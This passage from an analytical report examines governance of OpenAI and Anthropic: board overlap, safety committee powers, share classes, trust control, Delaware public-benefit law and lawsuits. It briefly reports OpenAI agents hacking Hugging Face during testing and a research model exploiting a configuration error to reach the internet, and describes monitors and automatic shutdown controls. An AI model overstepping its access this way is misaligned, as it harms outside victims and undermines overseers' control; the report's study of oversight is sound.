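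Kolter's right to information may not have helped. He is entitled to whatever the company's directors receive, including any additional safety information. If employees don't report a problem to those directors, he won't learn of it through this right. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority while the people running the tests had real authority.

The incident also happened during testing, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The broader approval right might have, if it covers how OpenAI tests unreleased models. The committee's only publicly known action was to begin overseeing the investigation afterwards.

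California sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from investigators. The allegations are unproven, but they suggest that at least one of the two attorneys general no longer trusts OpenAI to report its own problems.

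### Who ordered the training pauses?

OpenAI has stopped some of its most important work more than once since the break-in. It first halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted each one after making it safer. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

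The announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives two reasons for the pause: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The announcement attributes the pause only to "we" and does not mention the SSC.

The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes does not identify who ordered this pause either.

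If the SSC ordered either pause, it was the strongest known use of the Foundation's power. If management ordered them, they are good evidence that OpenAI's current managers will sometimes sacrifice a lot for safety, but weak evidence that the control structure works, since another chief executive might choose differently. The September pause is more encouraging than the August one because OpenAI's own monitors found the problem, whereas in July an outside victim had to alert the company.

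OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work without waiting for approval. A separate system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job, and frontier research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. An executive worried about a deadline therefore can't prevent a pause just by doing nothing. People still have to decide when to restart, and the safety guidelines OpenAI proposed in September would let senior managers veto a restart. OpenAI has not explained what part, if any, the SSC would play.

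### Overlapping boards and part-time overseers

Fama and Jensen recommended separating the people who run a business from the people who check them. OpenAI's Foundation and company are separate organisations, but in September 2026 all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To remove a director of the company, they would have to remove a colleague or themselves. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps to oversee the company he runs.

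Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Two new directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July. Both run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, and customers tend to want better products soon, though they may well want safe ones too.

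There is a reasonable case for overlapping boards. Directors who attend the company's meetings learn things that a separate nonprofit board would hear late or not at all, and a board that knows little can't overrule managers sensibly. The directors also owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation. OpenAI must train them every year on their duties to each board, but the company's own compliance officer helps deliver the training.

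Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worried about directors who serve on both boards, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

OpenAI partly answered this criticism in September, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, though he attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded a nonprofit in the same field. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that people who challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

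Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation two directors who are not on the company's board, which satisfies Delaware's condition about a month before the deadline. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano would not count if "current" meant a director in October 2025, but it seems more natural to read it as a director at the deadline.

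Christiano probably matters more for his expertise than for his vote. A committee member who can find the flaw in a safety test is much harder to mislead than one who has to trust the summary. But nine directors still sat on both boards when he joined, unless someone had left in the meantime. He also has limited time to examine a very complicated company, because he kept his government job as a senior adviser on AI standards. In that job, he must recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

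Full-time staff could do some of that work. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the ones it has announced work mostly on grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive and no publicly known employees dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

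It makes sense for most safety researchers to work at the company, where the models are, but the SSC needs people who can check the researchers' conclusions and who don't depend on the company's managers for promotion. The company must already lend the Foundation staff and resources free of charge when the Foundation asks. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC has no staff, it is probably because the Foundation has not insisted on any.

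### The annual report and a stock market listing

OpenAI's first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. In September, before the report had appeared, the campaign Not For Private Gain published its assessment. The campaign asked OpenAI to use the report to publish the contract language that defines the SSC's approval right, list the occasions when the committee delayed a model, and disclose what staff the committee has. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreement requires only a public report that demonstrates progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply with a document that is mostly about charitable grants.

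OpenAI may also have to disclose more soon if it goes public. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, but said it had not decided on the timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, the Associated Press reported. In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation could keep appointing every director through its Class N shares while investors traded ordinary shares. Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's financial stake but not its power over the board. To give new investors votes on directors, the company would generally need the Foundation's written approval. California would get 21 days' notice of any change that materially weakened the Class N rights.

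The SSC's position is less certain, because its approval right rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. The company can't cancel the contract's protections alone, but it and the Foundation, whose boards share nine members, could agree to amend the contract. They would have to notify California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. That would give the state time to object, but the memorandum does not expressly give it a veto.

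If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose to investors its finances, its directors' business ties and the rights attached to each kind of share. Its prospectus should therefore show whether other shareholders can remove directors, and might include the SSC's contract if OpenAI's lawyers consider it important enough to investors.

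## How do a trust, the founders and the staff share control of Anthropic?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, with shares that began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little say in running the company. Anthropic's seven founders control just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect four of the seven directors. Staff have a smaller role, but their votes could settle a dispute between the founders and the trust.

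Anthropic laid out these terms on October 26 in a preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the day trading began, Stokel-Walker described the same division of power between the founders and the trust.

### Five classes of share

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
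| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The LTBT | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Staff other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The public can buy only Class A shares. However many of these Anthropic issues, together they never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, and the company warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". The founders own Class A shares too. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven. Before the listing, Reuters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in a report KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*. At that valuation, each founder's shares would be worth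 about $20 billion.

Class N shares have the same claim on profits but no votes, so Amazon and Google can't use them to oppose management. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they become voting Class A shares. That wouldn't threaten the founders' majority, because it would only divide the same 49.9% among more shares. Anthropic has also put Class N shares equal to about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

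Class T is a single share with one purpose, which is to let the trust choose directors. It has no expiry date.

Class F is also a single share. Its vote determines most shareholder resolutions and who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. New share issues cannot dilute it, and the founders can keep control without keeping much of their own money in the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If all seven do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still control the general vote. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the group votes.

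Fama and Jensen's reasoning suggests that this gap between votes and ownership is worrying, because people who own 2% of a company bear only 2% of its losses. But they would also get only 2% of the profit from rushing out a dangerous model. As the founders give away more, they become more like trustees, and more depends on their judgment.

Class E gives staff votes on a short list of matters. The list appears to include disputes over one particular seat on the board.

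### The seat that gives the trust its majority

The trust can fill three of its four board seats as it likes. The fourth is for a "designated" director. If the board's nominating committee opposes the trust's choice for this seat, it can withhold approval and put the choice to a staff vote. The committee can do the same if the trust removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

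The founders decide three of the seven seats and the trust freely decides another three, so the trust has a majority only if it can also fill the designated seat with someone it wants.

Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, so she is allowed to serve on the committee.

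An empty seat also helps the founders, because a board of six can tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force shortly before the listing, found that the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the rule still applies, Dario Amodei decides when the board splits evenly. He would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would not be enough to dismiss him.

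Anthropic's board was evenly divided in late October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. When Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. But Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

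Directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them. They owe their duties to the company, and the trust cannot tell Hastings or Narasimhan how to vote. Razavi might be harder on the founders than some of the directors the trust chose, but the trust would be unwise to rely on that if it wanted to overrule the founders in a serious dispute.

### What the trustees learn, and when

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so each needs the others' support every year to stay. Four seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. Two of those trustees had joined very recently, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in June and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

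Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust in advance of certain actions. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably gave the trust time to stop such a deal through its directors.

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees much less warning of an ordinary release, because they see the executives' decision only after it is final. A trustee could therefore hear in advance about a plan to hand a powerful model to another company, but learn of a decision to sell millions of people access to the same model only after it was made.

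The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Anthropic states explicitly in its prospectus (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can influence Claude only indirectly, by choosing directors, who supervise the executives. The executives and their staff decide how to train Claude and what it may do.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but this power covers only the exceptional releases that need its approval and the choice of outside reviewers for Anthropic's risk assessments. For nearly everything else, it can only persuade people or replace directors.

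### Three disputes

Suppose Anthropic's public shareholders want it to release models faster. They propose a resolution, and every Class A shareholder except the founders votes for it. The founders can defeat it with their Class F votes alone. The shareholders can't replace the board either, because the trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. They can only sell their shares, complain publicly, or sue. A falling share price could hurt Anthropic, since it pays its staff partly in shares, but the founders could put up with that for years without losing their jobs.

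The share structure protects very well against investors who want Anthropic to speed up, but much less well against founders who want the same. Public shareholders could neither force the founders to speed up nor stop them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases, so resistance to the founders would most likely come from the officer, and then from the directors the trust elected.

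If the founders and the trust disagreed over a director, the outcome would depend on the seat. If the trust wants a fierce critic of the company in one of its three unrestricted seats, the founders have no formal way to block her. If it wants her in the designated seat, the nominating committee can call a staff vote, and she joins the board if the staff side with the trust. If they side with the committee, the trust would presumably have to find someone else, and the board could be deadlocked three to three until it does.

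The trust has no vote on the founders' three seats, so it can't remove Dario Amodei from the board. Its four directors could dismiss him as chief executive if they all agreed. He could then stay on as a director and help supervise his replacement, because his fellow founders could keep re-electing him.

Staff votes would be hard to predict. Staff work for the founders, and many own shares that would lose value if Anthropic slowed down. But many joined because they were worried about AI, and might distrust managers who tried to keep a safety-minded director off the board. The founders can't vote Class E shares themselves, which makes the result less predictable. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote when its board dismissed Sam Altman, so they could only protest or threaten to leave.

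The founders might also disagree with each other. They cast the Class F votes as a block, by majority, so four of the seven can commit all 50.1%. If there is no majority, the block must split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Say a fraction *p* of the Class A votes support a proposal. Its total support is then

0.499*p* + 0.501*p* = *p*

and the Class A shareholders decide the matter. In a simple yes-or-no vote, seven founders can't tie unless someone abstains. If one left, however, the other six could split three against three. Each camp would still have about 720 million Class A shares of its own, if nobody had given any away, and those could matter in a close vote.

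As founders leave, each remaining founder gains power. Once only three remain, two of them can cast 50.1% of the general vote. If those three included both Amodeis, the two siblings could decide every general shareholder vote. Class F lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so a single founder can't keep control for long.

After that, Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Directors would serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Even if the trust had lost its special share, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of a seven-member board. As long as the trust kept that share, it would still elect the majority, and it would no longer face founders with half the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz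 (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### How the trust got its seats

Under the 2023 design, the trust would gain power in steps as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or by September 2027.

Earlier versions of the charter referred to a secret list of decisions that needed approval from either the director elected by investors or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means at least five directors, so four directors from the trust, though a majority, couldn't have made any of those decisions on their own. The rule was gone from the charter by October 2026, but loops suspects that a separate, unpublished agreement with investors still gave their director some powers.

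The founders gained the most from the changes at the listing. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and the investors elected one, while the founders had no special votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed the plan to give them extra votes in August, and described it as protection from outside shareholders. The founders' votes now decide all three of those seats. The trust kept its four seats, but one is now open to a challenge.

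### Can shareholders still abolish the trust?

In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust, or remove its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case an untested arrangement went badly wrong, but it was also easy to criticize. An academic paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June treats this power to terminate the trust as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, but still concludes that Anthropic's model is better.

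In 2023 and 2024, critics worried mainly that outsiders couldn't read the trust agreement and that the wrong people might gather enough votes to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the agreement might leave the trust without real power even if nobody had meant to sabotage it. Amazon and Google were investing heavily, and an activist investor could in theory buy enough shares to overrule the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell after the share price rose.

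The listing has mostly dealt with the worry about hostile investors. Before it, the threshold people usually quoted was 85% of shareholder votes. Outside investors cannot reach that now in a general vote, because Class A carries only 49.9% of the votes and Class N carries none. The founders cannot reach it alone either, because they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including those from their own shares.

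However, the 85% figure is probably no longer the relevant one. When loops read the charter in force in early October, it contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

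The listing then added the founders' share and the staff's votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The vote over the designated director alone would justify that description, since it can take away the trust's majority. A right to abolish the trust would be far more serious. Either way, the trust's control depends mainly on the founders and staff, because outside investors almost certainly can't overturn the trust on their own.

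Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust loses its share. If the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules that protect the company's public purpose. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is a reasonable aim for an experiment that might fail, but a future management that found the trust inconvenient would also ask for flexibility.

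### How independent is the trust?

Supporters think the trust remedies directors' usual dependence on shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main innovation because it lets people other than investors choose directors. The trustees can refuse to reappoint a director who always sides with management, and they lose no money if the share price then falls.

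That is an advantage over Meta, where Zuckerberg controls the board, and over OpenAI, where the Foundation has a large stake in the company and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic also defends the founders' 50.1% by arguing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the special share, a long pause could lead investors to vote out the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust would also be the mission's only protection from stock market pressure. With both in place, an investor who wants to change the company's direction has to persuade the trustees and the founders.

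The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. They also choose their own colleagues, which keeps investors out but could leave the group with the same blind spots for a long time. With four trustees in office instead of five, they can also deadlock.

Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. His objection is supported by the fact that none of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, even though Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise it wants the trust to have. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the trust's first members but left in 2024.

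General experience has some value here. In October, Narasimhan, whom the trust elected to the board, and Liddell were the two members of its safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the evidence is good enough. But a drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a medicine, whereas Anthropic's executives mostly judge for themselves whether the evidence is good enough.

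Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Before the listing, there was an unpublished voting agreement in addition to the trust agreement, and the charter implied that the trust had signed it. The voting agreement might have committed the trust to choosing directors in a particular way, which would have left the trust less free than it looked. The announcement that Liddell had joined the board also left out that the trust had chosen him, so loops had to work this out by elimination. Publishing both agreements would do Anthropic little harm if they are as protective as it suggests.

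A lucrative release would be a much harder test than an appointment. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to check whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. If the trustees learned a week before launch that the founders were about to release a model the trustees considered reckless, they couldn't order a delay unless the release fell under one of their few vetoes. They could ask the directors to tell the chief executive to wait, which would take four votes on a full board. If the designated seat were empty, they would need the vote of at least one director elected by the founders' votes. They could also replace any of their own directors who refused to help, but finding someone suitable within a week would be difficult, and the trust recently left a board seat empty for more than five months.

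## Can anyone enforce a developer's public mission in court?

If trustees or directors fail to defend a company's mission, very few people can ask a court to do it. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue when its directors neglect the mission, but Delaware law makes it hard for them to win. Members of the public can't sue on that ground. State attorneys general could also take action against OpenAI, because a charity controls it.

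### What the law requires of directors

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially.

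The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance these interests, but section 365 does not specify how much weight each should get. A board may therefore satisfy it whether it nearly always favours profit or nearly always favours safety.

The section also protects directors from lawsuits. It treats a director as having fulfilled her duties to the company and its shareholders if her decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A judge applying that last test asks only whether any sensible person could have made the decision, not whether it was wise.

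Owning shares doesn't normally make a director "interested". With about $20 billion in Anthropic shares, Dario Amodei could therefore vote to release a model early and still count as disinterested.

Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware companies can use their charters to spare directors from paying damages, except for serious wrongs such as bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest. A shareholder who won would then probably get a court order rather than money from the directors. A company can choose a stricter rule in its charter, which would be an easy way to show that it takes its mission seriously.

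The reporting rules are similarly loose. A PBC must tell its shareholders at least every two years how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board sets the goals and chooses how to measure progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Who may sue, and how much stock it takes

Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

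At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the company is worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few big investors could sue without forming a group. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic, 2% would be worth $30 billion. But since Anthropic listed its shares in November, $2 million in shares has been enough to sue, which is about one share in every 750,000.

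A stock market listing therefore makes a PBC's mission easier to enforce in one respect, though it also exposes the company to investors who care mostly about profit. A campaign group could raise $2 million from its members and buy the shares it needs to sue. It would probably have to buy them before the decision it wanted to challenge, because Delaware generally doesn't let shareholders sue on the company's behalf over decisions made before they owned shares.

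People harmed by the company don't have this right. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty because of that harm or their interest in the public benefit. Hugging Face could presumably sue OpenAI under ordinary law for damage from the July break-in, but it couldn't argue that OpenAI's directors had broken a duty to balance Hugging Face's interests against profit.

### Drakes Landing: the first test

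For 13 years after Delaware created PBCs, its courts said almost nothing about what PBC directors owe shareholders. On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, ruled on the question in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The fullest account is Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

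The company was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. In early 2025 it was short of cash, and its loan agreements required it to have $17 million by January 31. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares. They offered $20 million more if they could convert their existing debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 when MPower sold shares in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company.

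MPower's board gave the decision to three independent directors, who hired their own advisers and looked for better offers. Shareholders with more than half of the stock demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers had also recommended. The three directors approved the deal without a vote, and holders of roughly 30% of the shares sued them and the funds.

The shareholders relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to focus on price would contradict their duty to balance price against other interests.

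Cook then dismissed the suit because the complaint gave no adequate reason to think the directors had lost the protection of section 365. The shareholders conceded that they couldn't allege gross negligence and that the three directors were independent. They challenged only the search for better offers, which concerns shareholders' money. Cook suggested that even under a stricter test, they would have had to show that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. He read the requirement of sound judgment as a ban on waste, where a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, but MPower got money it urgently needed.

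The funds also won. If the law treats directors as having fulfilled their duties, no one else can be liable for assisting a breach. An investor that persuades a PBC's board to accept harsh terms is therefore safer, though it can still be liable for its own conduct.

Cook left open whether judges should examine how reasonably a PBC's board balanced the three interests when it sells control. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) treats this "PBC enhanced scrutiny" as possible, but Cook wrote that the complaint would "almost certainly" have failed that test too. He also didn't settle what "informed" means or address what a controlling shareholder owes everyone else, a question that matters for any developer whose founders control the votes.

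Future plaintiffs could do better. The plaintiffs in this case hadn't used their right to request MPower's internal records before suing, so they had little evidence of what the directors had discussed. A higher court could also disagree with Cook.

### Free to protect the mission, and free to neglect it

Suppose a PBC that develops AI decides to sell itself. One bidder offers $500 billion and promises to keep the company's safety team, while another offers $600 billion and plans to dismiss it. Under *Revlon*, an ordinary company's directors would face heavy pressure to take the higher offer. The PBC's directors can take the lower one, and can do so much more confidently after *Drakes Landing*. Morrison Foerster notes that some lawyers call this defence against unwanted buyers a "sweet pill".

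But the directors can also take the $600 billion, and they would probably have the same protection if they read the reports, had no conflict of interest and thought the extra money justified the risk. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". How well that flexibility serves the public depends on the directors.

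For example, the shareholders' complaint included nothing about whether the deal was good for MPower's students, and the shareholders' lawyers argued only later that the directors had done no balancing at all. The students could not have brought the claim themselves. *Drakes Landing* is therefore good evidence that PBC directors can resist shareholders who want more money, but almost no evidence about what happens to directors who abandon the mission. No shareholder has yet directly asked a Delaware court to decide that question.

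### What the attorneys general can do

A charity has no owners to check how it uses its assets, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. The OpenAI Foundation's assets include its stake in the company and its power to choose the company's directors. If the Foundation gave up either for too little, or let the company ignore the mission, an attorney general could investigate and go to court. In general, courts can block a charity's transactions, order the return of its assets and remove its directors for serious breaches of duty.

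OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware make its mission easier to enforce, because a state can point to a specific promise instead of arguing about what "benefits all of humanity" means. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in them. If OpenAI broke one, presumably California could ask a judge to order it to comply, and Delaware's attorney general could object to the restructuring after all. A judge would probably be very reluctant to undo the whole restructuring now that investors have put in so much more money, but more willing to order something narrower, such as giving the Safety and Security Committee the staff it needs.

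California has another option under SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which lets the attorney general seek fines when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with this law. Not For Private Gain objects that this document leaves out important promises from the older Preparedness Framework, including the one to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI can therefore break some of its strongest promises without risking these fines. The fines are also tiny for a company of its size, at most $1 million per violation.

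The biggest weakness is that an attorney general can choose not to act. Both attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and the public can't force them to sue. They also need to know about a breach, which is hard when the contract defining the committee's powers is secret. California's November lawsuit over the summer's hacking shows that at least one of them will take OpenAI to court, but it came only after a public disaster.

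### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's public mission himself, which is part of the attorneys general's job. He helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

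Musk began with 26 claims. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), three sought to recover money for the nonprofit, and the judge dismissed them because Musk had no right to sue on its behalf. His remaining claims depended on his position as a donor. The main claims at trial were that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves and had broken a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use his gifts for their intended charitable purpose.

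According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI before the jury to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had wanted control for himself. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk wanted Altman off the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. One of his experts traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

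The jury considered none of this, because it decided that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits* explains that he had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that both deadlines had passed, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the business dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits.

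On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, all nine jurors agreed with OpenAI. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by May 26 his lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, which the verdict didn't cover. The appeal looks difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and DW quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one.

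The verdict established only that Musk sued too late. The case did not decide whether his gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached it, or whether the 2025 restructuring was fair to the charity, although OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict "substantive".

Even so, the result is discouraging for other donors. OpenAI changed in stages over several years, so a donor may have little harm to show at first and may run out of time to sue while waiting for proof. California's attorney general has much longer, ten years, to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

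### Who could stop a board that ignored its mission?

Suppose a board needs revenue and lets management release a model that the company's own researchers consider dangerous.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could halt the release, and the Foundation could replace the company's directors. If neither acted, perhaps because nearly all the same people sit on the Foundation's and the company's boards, California or Delaware could sue. Of the three kinds of company, only the kind controlled by a charity clearly gives a public official the right to sue over the mission itself.

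At Anthropic, the trustees could replace the directors they elect, but it's less clear who could make the trustees act. Under the trust's 2023 design, the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, but the current agreement isn't public. An attorney general could probably supervise the trust only if the law regards its purpose as charitable, which no court has decided. Shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue the directors, but the directors would probably win by pointing to the risk reports they had read and the reasons they had given.

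A plain PBC has neither a charity nor a trust above it, so enforcing its mission depends on the shareholders. They can elect new directors or sue, but they also profit from the company's releases. Since 2020, Delaware has required only an ordinary majority of shareholder votes to turn a PBC into a conventional company. A founder who holds that majority can choose the board, keep it in place after a reckless release, and then vote to remove the public mission from the charter.

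## How does commercial pressure change who decides?

A developer can keep its charter unchanged and still lose much of its freedom, because it depends on people who can refuse to help it, whether or not they have a seat on the board. Investors can withhold money, suppliers can withhold computers, and staff can leave. Rivals and government customers can also put a cautious developer at a disadvantage.

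### Investors who attach conditions

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Its nonprofit still controlled the business and capped investors' profits. The new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

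The investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they made it very expensive for the board to refuse the restructuring. OpenAI completed it two months before SoftBank's deadline. The restructuring removed the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares, while the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors. SoftBank still paid in full, which suggests it cared more about uncapped profits than about who chose the board.

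The deadline probably also gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware leverage. OpenAI needed them not to object, and it stood to lose $20 billion if they held out.

### Suppliers that lend money and own shares

OpenAI long relied on Microsoft for computing power as well as money. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review. An ordinary shareholder cannot make a comparable threat, because a company keeps working when someone sells its shares.

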